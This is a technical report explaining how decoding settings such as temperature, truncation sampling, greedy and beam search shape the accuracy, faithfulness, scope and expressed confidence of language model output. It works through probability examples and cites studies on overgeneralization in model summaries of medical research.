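# How decoding settings affect the accuracy, scope and stated confidence of language model output

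## How a model's probabilities become text, and what fidelity means

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model to repeat the process.

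Programmers can change the decoding rule without retraining the model, usually through a setting called temperature. They are often advised to lower the temperature when facts matter, as an easy way to improve accuracy. Whether this advice is sound depends on how the setting changes the probabilities and on how accuracy is defined.

### The decoding rules

Suppose a model has written "In youths with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide" and only three tokens can follow: "improves" with probability 0.5, "improved" with 0.3 and "may" with 0.2. (The numbers are invented, and a real list would be far longer.) Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "improves" on every run. Plain sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "improved" in about three runs out of ten.

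Temperature, written T, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The rule raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + ... + pₙ^(1/T))

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38. Dividing each by 0.38 gives the middle column below. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention T = 0 means the limit, which puts all the probability on the most likely token and is equivalent to greedy decoding.

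| Next token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| improves | 0.500 | 0.658 | 1 |
| improved | 0.300 | 0.237 | 0 |
| may | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0 |

Temperatures above 1 instead bring the probabilities of all tokens closer to equal. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no temperature changes the ranking, so "improves" stays ahead of "improved" at every setting. Their guarantees cover a single draw, but deployed systems apply temperature to each token separately, which is not the same as applying it to whole outputs.

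No temperature above zero removes a token altogether, but truncation sampling removes improbable tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens; with k = 2, the word "may" drops out of the example and the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when one continuation dominates than when many are plausible. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's.

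The difference between top-p and min-p becomes clear at high temperature. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) gives an example in which a model predicts the next word in a sentence defining a rainbow by the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1, the model gave "light" a probability of 98.3%. At T = 3, that fell to 34.4%, and top-p kept "water" and "a" among the candidates, while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight".

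Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable complete output, called the mode. Suppose "improves" has probability 0.5 and its best continuation has probability 0.4, while "improved" has probability 0.3 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "improves" and produces a pair with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, although the best pair starting with "improved" has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Beam search, an older method, looks for the mode by extending several partial outputs in parallel.

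All these rules operate on the model's probabilities, which depend on its training. A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on instructions, preferences or rewards. This tends to narrow the range of outputs, so a temperature that greatly changes a base model's text may barely change an assistant's.

### Repetition and the unreliable tail

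Much of the suspicion of greedy decoding comes from one set of experiments on a base model. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. By that measure, 73.66% of passages were repetitive under greedy decoding and 28.94% under beam search, compared with 0.28% of human-written passages. Given the start of a news story about stranded whales, the model repeatedly wrote under beam search that strandings had risen by 50 per cent.

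Part of the reason is that each time a phrase recurred, the model gave it a higher probability of recurring again. But Holtzman and colleagues also argued that likelihood is the wrong thing to maximize. They found that human writing has a much lower probability per token than beam-search text, because it keeps using less predictable and more informative words. They conjectured that this is intrinsic to language, since people avoid stating the obvious, and that models trained one word at a time therefore favor "the lowest common denominator, rather than informative language".

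Sampling from the full list hardly ever looped (0.22%), but the text was close to incoherent, and the whale story included an unknown creature called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blamed an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable, that together carry too much weight. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, the chance of avoiding it for 500 tokens is 0.97 to the power 500, or less than one in a million. Every token drawn from the tail also becomes context for what follows. The 2019 paper's remedy was top-p sampling, which with p = 0.95 kept repetition to 0.36% and produced text about as predictable, by the model's own probabilities, as human writing.

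Later studies found less looping in some models than in others. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) reports far less repetition from post-trained models, even under greedy search. But looping reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. With greedy decoding, the small OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger teacher model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would not loop so much more often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to errors in the student's learned probabilities, which greedy decoding exposes. Raising the temperature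 removed most loops, but the student's answers were still longer than the teacher's.

The 2019 experiments measured repetition, diversity, predictability and how typical the text seemed to human readers, but not whether it was true. Bland text can be accurate, and a well-written paragraph about the umidauda would still describe something that does not exist.

### Four ways for a sentence to go wrong

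In this report, epistemic fidelity means how well an output matches four things: the facts, its source, the limits of the evidence, and the model's own uncertainty. For example, suppose a model has to summarize the conclusion of a clinical trial described in *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*. In the trial, 154 patients aged 10 to 17 received weekly injections of dulaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks. The published conclusion, paraphrased, was that each of two doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over that period in youths with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index.

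| Summary | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes." | None |
| "Over 26 weeks, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar no better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes." | Truth |
| The faultless sentence, plus: "US regulators have approved the drug from age ten." | Faithfulness to the source |
| "Dulaglutide controls blood sugar in young people with diabetes." | Scope |
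| "The trial certainly lasted 26 weeks," from a model that gives other durations when asked again | Match between expressed and actual uncertainty |

A language model's training does not aim directly at truth, in the sense of agreement with the world. A probability of 0.7 for a token is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next, as Aboulalaâ stresses, and does not by itself show whether the resulting statement is correct. The model can assign a high probability to a false sentence that reads like many true ones.

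Faithfulness is agreement with the text the model was given. The added remark about regulators is true, since the drug does have that approval, but it is unfaithful because the conclusion being summarized does not contain it. If the source had misprinted the duration as 62 weeks, a summary that copied the misprint would be faithful but false. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an answer as unfaithful if any claim in it lacks support in the reference text, and as incorrect only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is untrue.

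Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 model answers for factual correctness and compared the labels with verdicts from AI judges. For most pairings of judge and answering model, telling the judge to assess correctness instead of faithfulness brought its verdicts closer to the human labels. If a higher temperature adds both true and false details, a study of its effect that scores faithfulness will penalize both, while one that scores correctness will penalize only the false ones. Faithfulness is usually the right test for a summary, but often not for an open question.

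Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both failures, which adds to the confusion. *HalluLens* (2025) proposes reserving it for conflict with the user's input or the training data, and calling agreement with established knowledge "factuality". The narrower terms "embellishment" and "fabrication" are more useful here. An embellishment is an added detail that neither the source nor the facts support, such as a claim that the drug's benefit lasted five years. A fabrication is a specific answer to a question that the material leaves open, such as a dollar figure for the trial's cost.

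The scope of a claim is the range of people, times, doses and comparisons it covers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, look for three kinds of broadening. A summary may turn a statement about particular people, or a stated number of them, into an unquantified one about a whole category, move a past-tense result into the present tense, or turn a description into a recommendation. In one of their cases, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarized the dulaglutide conclusion as saying that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such youths. This version omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and adds the word "safe".

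That sentence is an overgeneralization because it claims more than its source supports, even though it may well be true and regulators evidently thought the drug fit to approve. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the broader claims with the original text and did not judge whether other evidence warranted them. That standard is reasonable when the user has asked only for a summary.

The last part of fidelity is whether the text sounds as confident as the model is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimate a model's actual confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times and counting the answers that contradict the sentence. If four answers in ten give a different duration for the trial, the confidence in "26 weeks" is 0.6, and "certainly" overstates it even though the figure is right. Across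 13 models and 11 datasets, they found that the confidence behind a phrase such as "I think" was fairly steady within one kind of task but shifted between tasks. Different hedges also corresponded to similar levels of confidence. A model's wording is therefore a weak guide to how consistent its repeated answers would be.

### Two hypotheses about low temperature

The amplification hypothesis holds that greedy or low-temperature decoding amplifies common phrasings that omit a finding's limits. It applies the "lowest common denominator" conjecture about dull prose to broad claims as well. For example, "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control" follows a very common pattern, but many specific qualifiers could narrow it, so each may get only part of the remaining probability.

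Pipis and colleagues prove a result of this kind for steps in reasoning. Suppose the training data contain the correct next step 70% of the time and an easy restatement 30% of the time, but the model cannot distinguish the correct step from nine others. Training then spreads the 70% evenly over ten candidates at 7% each, so greedy decoding picks the restatement, at 30%. Qualifiers in a summary may behave like hard steps in a proof, but this is a reasonable guess rather than a proven result.

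An increase in overgeneralization at lower temperatures, with the model, prompt and source texts held fixed, would be evidence for amplification, and a decrease would be evidence against it.

The suppression hypothesis holds that low temperature suppresses unsupported detail because invented details tend to be among the less probable tokens. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* provides some direct support, since the three methods that scored best on FActScore were all deterministic (they involve no random draw). FActScore breaks generated text into single claims and checks each one. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise recommend a temperature of 0 for high-stakes summaries.

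If lowering the temperature suppresses embellishments and fabrications, there should be fewer of them per claim as temperature falls. They have to be counted per claim because a text that asserts less will contain fewer errors, whatever its quality. Errors that persist at T = 0 would be evidence against suppression, since greedy decoding repeats a false answer on every run if that answer is the most probable one.

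Both hypotheses could be true. The amplification hypothesis is mainly about what the text omits and Peters and Chin-Yee's is mainly about what it adds, so lowering the temperature could remove both an invented five-year benefit and the genuine 26-week limit from a summary. The hypotheses conflict over scope, where Peters and Chin-Yee expect low temperature to help and the amplification hypothesis predicts harm. The effect on scope depends on which wording is most probable. In the three-token example, the present tense was most probable, so lowering the temperature made the broad claim certain to appear. If the probabilities of "improves" and "improved" were swapped, the same change in temperature would make the past tense certain to appear instead.

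## What the mathematics predicts about low temperature

The temperature formula takes only a list of probabilities, so anyone can try both hypotheses on paper before running a model. The probabilities in the worked examples are invented, but the arithmetic is exact. Both hypotheses hold for one set of numbers, but a small change to those numbers reverses the effect that the amplification hypothesis predicts.

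### Qualifiers near one half, embellishments far below it

Suppose a summary of the dulaglutide trial should mention three limits: the patients' ages, the 26-week duration and the placebo comparison. The model includes each one with probability 0.4 and omits it with probability 0.6, independently of the other two. At T = 1, all three appear in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of summaries. At T = 0.5, the chance of including each limit drops to 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.31, and all three appear in 2.9% of summaries. Greedy decoding always omits all three. The amplification hypothesis predicts this change from a mild tendency to omit limits to a consistent one.

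If the model instead keeps each qualifier with probability 0.6, all three survive in 21.6% of summaries at T = 1, in 33.2% at T = 0.5, and in every summary under greedy decoding. As with "improves" and "improved", low temperature favors whichever option was already more likely.

The chance of an embellishment is probably much further from one half. Suppose each sentence of a 20-sentence answer has a 5% chance of containing an invented detail at T = 1. The chance of at least one in the whole answer is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At T = 0.5, the chance falls to about 0.28% per sentence and 5.4% for the whole answer, and under greedy decoding both are zero.

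| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three qualifiers survive, each with probability 0.4 | 6.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| All three qualifiers survive, each with probability 0.6 | 21.6% | 33.2% | 100% |
| At least one embellishment in 20 sentences, each with probability 0.05 | 64% | 5.4% | 0% |

The top and bottom rows can describe the same model, in which case both hypotheses are true of it, but lowering the temperature reduces embellishments much faster than qualifications. In a choice between two options, temperature raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, odds of 2 to 3 (a probability of 0.4) become 4 to 9, while odds of 1 to 19 (a probability of 0.05) become 1 to 361. At T = 0.8, the chance of an embellished answer drops from 64% to 39%, while the share of fully qualified summaries drops only from 6.4% to 5.3%. If real probabilities resembled these, a slightly lowered temperature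 would be a better trade-off than greedy decoding.

A model may be more likely than not to keep some qualifiers and to drop others. If at T = 1 it keeps two qualifiers with probability 0.6 and a third with probability 0.4, all three survive in 14.4% of summaries. At T = 0.5 they survive in 14.7%, but under greedy decoding they never do, because the model always drops the third. A study that compared only T = 1 with T = 0.5 would show almost no effect.

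These figures also depend on the assumption that the qualifiers are independent. A model that has just mentioned the patients' ages may be more likely to mention the 26 weeks. In the extreme case, the first choice determines the other two, and all three qualifiers appear in 40% of summaries at T = 1 and 31% at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding still omits them every time, but at temperatures between 0 and 1 the share of summaries that keep all three falls proportionally less than it would for independent qualifiers.

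### When many wordings share an opening

So far each qualifier has been a yes-or-no choice. In practice a model can usually word a qualified claim in many ways but a bare one in only a few. Suppose the bare claim "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control" has probability 0.3, and seven differently worded qualified claims have probability 0.1 each. The bare claim is the most probable single output, even though 70% of samples at T = 1 include a qualifier.

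If all eight wordings start with different tokens, the first token determines which one is produced. At T = 0.5 the bare claim gets a weight of 0.3² = 0.09 and each qualified one gets 0.1² = 0.01, so the combined probability of the qualified wordings falls from 70% to 0.07 ÷ 0.16, or about 44%. Greedy decoding produces the bare claim. Pipis and colleagues' result about reasoning steps has the same form, with the correct step in place of the qualifier.

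But suppose the seven qualified claims all start with "In", as in "In youths with type 2 diabetes" or "In a 26-week trial", and only the bare one starts with "Dulaglutide". The first choice is then between "In" at 0.7 and "Dulaglutide" at 0.3. At T = 0.5 the weights are 0.49 and 0.09, and the qualified share *rises* to 84.5%. Greedy decoding takes "In" and produces a qualified claim, although that claim is only a third as probable as the bare one. Both cases start with the same eight outputs and probabilities, and differ only in where the wordings diverge.

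The suppression hypothesis has the same weakness. Suppose that after its last supported sentence a model either stops, with probability 0.45, or writes "Moreover" and then adds one of fifty equally likely invented details. The clean summary is the most likely single output, since each embellished one has a probability of only 0.011. Yet the share of embellished outputs rises as the temperature falls, from 55% at T = 1 to 60% at T = 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding. For low temperature to suppress embellishments, the openings that lead to invented details must be improbable, as well as the details themselves.

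### Tempering tokens and tempering whole outputs

These reversals happen because ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time. A different procedure would raise the probability of each complete output to the power 1/T and rescale once, over all possible outputs. For the eight wordings, this would give a qualified share of 44% at T = 0.5, whichever tokens they started with. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the ordinary procedure "myopic". In their example, a model can answer "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door", each with probability 0.3. Lowering the ordinary temperature favours "tap" as the first word, because the two "tap" answers have a combined probability of 0.6, and so makes "close door" less likely. Applying temperature to whole outputs would keep the three answers equally likely.

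Deployed systems use the myopic version because rescaling the probabilities of whole texts is computationally infeasible. It would require a sum over every possible text, and Aboulalaâ calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call ordinary low temperature an "exponent of sums" and whole-output tempering a "sum of exponents". At T = 0.5, ordinary temperature adds up the probabilities of everything that can follow "In" and then squares the total, which gives (7 × 0.1)² = 0.49. Whole-output tempering squares each probability before adding, giving 7 × 0.1² = 0.07. Ordinary low temperature therefore favors tokens that lead to many individually unlikely continuations. Karan and Du consider this a drawback because, in a reasoning problem, such a token can lead to a set of mediocre solutions. For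 the scope of a claim, this preference could help or harm, depending on whether the many continuations are qualified claims or invented details.

Ordinary temperature and whole-output tempering sometimes agree. At every step, ordinary temperature divides by a normalizer, the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two procedures coincide only if the product of these normalizers is the same for every output. This holds in the example with three independent qualifiers, where the normalizer is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 at each point, whatever came before. In the example with the shared opening, the product is 0.58 for the bare claim, which involves no further choice, but 0.58 ÷ 7 for each qualified claim, which involves a second choice among seven. Because that divisor is one seventh as large, ordinary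 temperature makes each qualified claim seven times more probable, relative to the bare one, than whole-output tempering would.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the size of the gap for any two candidate tokens a and b. Writing α for 1/T,

(odds of a against b, whole outputs) ÷ (odds of a against b, token by token) = exp[(1 − α)(Hₐ − H_b)]

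Here H is the Rényi entropy of order α, which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible endings after a token. It is zero when only one ending is possible and ln n when n endings are equally likely. For "In" against "Dulaglutide" at T = 0.5, the right-hand side is exp(−ln 7), or one seventh. Applying the temperature token by token gives odds of 5.44 to 1 in favor of a qualified claim, while applying it to whole outputs gives 0.78 to 1. The gap widens as the temperature falls, from a factor of 7 at T = 0.5 to 7³ = 343 at T = 0.25.

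Under token-by-token tempering, lowering the temperature can even make the output as a whole less predictable. Mattei and Loureiro construct a case with two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.01 after a 0, and with probability 0.51 after a 1. (These numbers follow the paper's parameter values; its prose swaps the two branches.) Lowering the temperature makes the first token more likely to be 1, and after a 1 the second token is much harder to predict. A moderate change in temperature does little to sharpen that second choice, because its two options are almost equally likely.

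| | T = 1 | T = 1/3 | T = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first token is 1 | 51% | 53% | 60% |
| Entropy of the two-token output, in nats | 1.074 | 1.058 | 1.077 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats. In this example, as T falls, entropy dips, climbs slightly above its starting value, then falls to zero as T approaches 0. If the temperature acted on the whole output at once, entropy could never rise as T fell. The rise here is tiny, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether real language models show it. But it happens for the same reason as in the "Moreover" example, where a slightly favored opening leads to a wide choice of endings.

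Shih and colleagues took the view that users want whole-output tempering and that ordinary temperature is a poor substitute. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models to imitate whole-output tempering and tested them on analogy questions where three of the four options shared a first word. With greedy decoding added, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 31.7% for the largest of three model sizes but fell from 27.5% to 23.0% for the smallest. Karan and Du changed only how the model is sampled. Their procedure writes a draft, regenerates it from a random position onward, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is. They report that on mathematics, coding and science problems, base models sampled this way nearly matched or beat the same models after reinforcement learning.

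The gains from power sampling may not come from matching the whole-output distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that power samplers never get close to that distribution on a realistic budget. They behave like a search for high-probability text, and drawing several low-temperature answers and keeping the most probable one often did about as well. Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the whole-output distribution much more closely. An instruction-tuned Qwen model trained this way scored 78.4% on competition mathematics, against 75.4% with ordinary low-temperature sampling, and 41.0% on graduate-level science questions, against 35.1%. A smaller Phi model gained two points on the mathematics and nothing on the science.

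Whole-output tempering can also put correct answers at a disadvantage, as it does the seven qualified claims. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) sampled eight solutions to each problem and combined them into one answer, first with equal weights and then with weights that imitate whole-output tempering at T = 0.25. The tempered weights made results worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In one setting they examined closely, the total weight on correct solutions to a typical problem rose from 43% to 46%, but the strongest wrong answer gained more, so the correct answer went from leading by 13 points to trailing by 7. They explain that several moderately probable routes can lead to the right answer while one very probable route leads to a wrong one, and that raising each route's probability to a power separately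 favors the very probable route.

Neither form of tempering is reliably more faithful than the other, because each favors a certain shape of distribution, and that shape has no fixed connection to the truth or scope of the output.

### Decoding as a decision with costs

Producing one output from a distribution over many is a decision, and the best decision depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p(y′) be the probability that y′ is the output that was wanted, and let u(y, y′) be the value of producing y in that case. The best output is the y that maximizes

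Σ p(y′) × u(y, y′), summed over all y′.

If an exact match scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the sum reduces to p(y), so the best output is the mode. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) makes this point about translation, and Aboulalaâ makes it about language models in general. The mode is guaranteed to be the best choice only if every inexact output is equally bad. Under this scoring, a summary that says "over 26 weeks" where the ideal one says "in a 26-week trial" gets 0, the same as a summary of a different drug.

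With any reasonable partial credit, the most probable output can have a lower expected score than another output. In the example with eight wordings, the bare claim has an expected score of 0.3. If a qualified claim gets credit c when the wanted answer is a differently worded qualified claim, its expected score is 0.1 + 0.6c, which exceeds 0.3 when c is greater than one third. Minimum Bayes risk decoding applies this idea by estimating expected scores from repeated samples.

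The same reasoning shows that greedy decoding treats wrongly omitting a qualifier and needlessly including it as equally harmful. Suppose the qualifier belongs in the text with probability p, wrongly omitting it does harm A, and needlessly including it does harm B. Including it is the better choice when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × B. If A and B are equal, that means including it when p is above one half, which is the greedy rule. At p = 0.4, including it is better whenever A is more than 1.5 times B. That condition seems easy to meet in a medical summary, since a needless "in youths" adds only two words to read, while a missing one could mislead a doctor about which patients the trial covered.

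The model's probabilities can be a poor estimate of p because they reflect the habits of the people who wrote the training data. If those writers habitually left out the age group, the model will give it a low probability however much it matters. A decision rule that accounts for some errors being worse than others can't by itself correct for this.

### The empty translation

A translation model's most probable output, its mode, can be a bad translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search method guaranteed to find the mode and ran it on a standard English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, the mode was an empty translation. Beam search missed the mode in most cases, even when it tracked 100 partial translations at once, and its translations were better as a result. Machine translation researchers had long assumed that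 a system should return its most probable translation and that beam search fell short only because it sometimes missed it.

They traced the problem to a bias toward short output. Each additional word multiplies the output's total probability by a number below 1. If a good 20-word translation averages a probability of 0.7 per word, its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 would therefore rank higher.

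Eikema and Aziz blamed the decision rule rather than the models. The models had learned a reasonable distribution, but its most probable output was a poor summary of it. They drew 1,000 random samples per sentence from translation models for German, Sinhala and Nepali, each paired with English. The empty translation appeared at least once in those samples for only 7% to 29% of held-out sentences, and for those sentences it appeared 1.2 times on average. Beam-search outputs were often rare too. On the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, they appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than one sentence in ten. Random samples generally resembled human translations more closely in length and vocabulary than beam-search outputs did.

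Single random samples still scored worse on average than beam search translations on the usual automatic measure, for every language pair and in both directions. The distribution as a whole can match human text even when an individual sample from it is mediocre.

The mode is not bad for every task. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) studied models that inflect single words, such as turning "walk" into "walked". The empty string was almost never the mode, and greedy decoding often found the mode. This task has few acceptable answers, so the probability isn't divided among many wordings. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts Eikema and Aziz's conclusion about translation but asks what causes bad modes and whether searching for high-probability text could still be useful.

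The bias toward short output persists in newer models. When Talwar and colleagues trained a Qwen base model to match its own whole-output distribution at T = 0.25, it collapsed into overly short answers. The instruction-tuned version did not, which they attribute to its having learned appropriate answer lengths during instruction tuning.

Choosing among complete outputs by their total probability can also cause overgeneralization, even in a model with no habit of omitting qualifiers. Qualifiers add words, and each added word lowers the total probability, so this method tends to favor shorter claims with fewer qualifiers. Greedy decoding does not compare complete outputs. It ends a sentence when the full stop is the most probable next token, however long the sentence has become. Evidence that the mode (the most probable complete output) is terse or bland therefore counts against beam search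 and whole-output tempering more directly than against a temperature of 0.

### Which side of one half

What the arithmetic can't supply is the probabilities themselves. No theorem about temperature says on which side of one half the qualifiers of a real model lie. (With more than two options, a qualifier has to beat the strongest rival, which may take less than one half.)

Under greedy decoding, whether a summary includes a qualifier could easily vary from one prompt to the next. If an instruction to "state the study's limits" raised the probability of each of the three qualifiers from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of fully qualified summaries would rise from 6.4% to 21.6% at T = 1, and from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding. Experiments at temperature 0 should therefore show larger differences between models and prompts than experiments at temperature 1, even if the underlying probabilities differ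 only a little.

The effect of greedy decoding depends on the probability of each qualifier, so a model's average rate of keeping qualifiers is not enough to predict it. Suppose a model keeps 40% of its qualifiers at T = 1. If every qualifier has a probability of 0.4, greedy decoding will drop them all. If half have a probability of 0.7 and half 0.1, the average is still 40%, but greedy decoding will keep half of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to check the model's probabilities at the points where a qualifier could appear, or compare its summaries across temperatures.

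## Experiments on the scope of claims in research summaries

In a study of 4,900 summaries, Peters and Chin-Yee directly tested whether temperature affects the scope of claims. Summaries written at T = 0 contained broad conclusions less often than those written at T = 0.7, which contradicts the amplification hypothesis. But only 400 summaries were written at T = 0, and the published coefficient is hard to interpret.

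### How the study counted broad claims

Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts, counting back from December 2023, from each of four general medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and four multidisciplinary journals, such as *Nature*. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, although the six newer models received only the 100 medical ones. Another 600 summaries were of full-length medical articles.

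Two researchers then checked the conclusions of every abstract, article and summary for the three kinds of broadening. These are examples of each, paraphrased:

| Kind of broadening | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Particular patients to a whole category | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations. (Llama 3.3 70B) |
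| Past tense to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not cause significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats. (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Description to recommendation | The findings have immediate implications for government communicators. | Government communicators should consider more formal designs. (Claude 2) |

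A text with at least one broad conclusion counted as "generalized", and a text with none counted as "restricted". A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them independently. Agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95. (Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.)

The yes-or-no label may measure little more than tense. For the four older models, in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the published number of summaries that broadened a restricted abstract equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This is probably because a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category, is in the present tense by definition. A summary that says "aspirin is less effective" is therefore both generic and in the present tense.

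Peters and Chin-Yee analyzed the labels with mixed-effects logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of a generalized text (the number of generalized texts for every restricted one). Each abstract had its own baseline, because some findings are easier to overstate than others and many models summarized the same abstract.

### Differences between models, prompts and human writers

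Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. The medical abstracts are more informative because models had few multidisciplinary abstracts left to broaden. They also allow a comparison of older and newer models on the same texts. The table shows the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the 20 abstracts that already had one, in percentage points. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash marks a combination with no published count.

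| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

The odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high in Llama 3.3's summaries as in the original abstracts, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. That is true of Meta's models and ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened fewer medical abstracts than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

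Across the study, asking for accuracy was associated with 1.90 times higher odds of a broad conclusion than using the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's share of broad conclusions rose by 41 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 7. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. A third prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

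None of these prompts specified what the model should preserve. "Keep the past tense and state who took part" is more specific than "do not introduce any inaccuracies" and could have a different effect. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers automatically add a past-tense instruction to users' prompts, but did not test this in the experiment.

For the full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new studies for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This ratio again varied widely between models, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo at T = 0.7 to 29 for DeepSeek. Experts writing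 for other doctors are a demanding comparison group because, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, university press officers have more reason to exaggerate.

### The effect of temperature

The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at T = 0 than at T = 0.7 (coefficient −1.432, odds ratio e^−1.432 = 0.24). Peters and Chin-Yee describe summaries with such conclusions as 76% "less likely", which is easy to misread as 76% fewer summaries. The reduction in the number of summaries depends on the starting rate. A rate of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, would fall to about 26%, or odds of 0.36 to 1. An 89% rate, which Llama 3.3 had on medical abstracts with the simple prompt, would fall to about 66%.

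The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.37 gives a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 88% lower odds, so a 60% rate could fall to anywhere from about 15% to 43%.

Only five of the ten models could have contributed to the 400 summaries at T = 0: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2, Llama 3.3 and Claude 2. Peters and Chin-Yee used these through an API, which let them set the temperature. They used the other five through chat websites, which do not offer that control. The published tables of counts cover only T = 0.7 and the chat websites, so they do not show how any one model's rate changed between T = 0.7 and T = 0.

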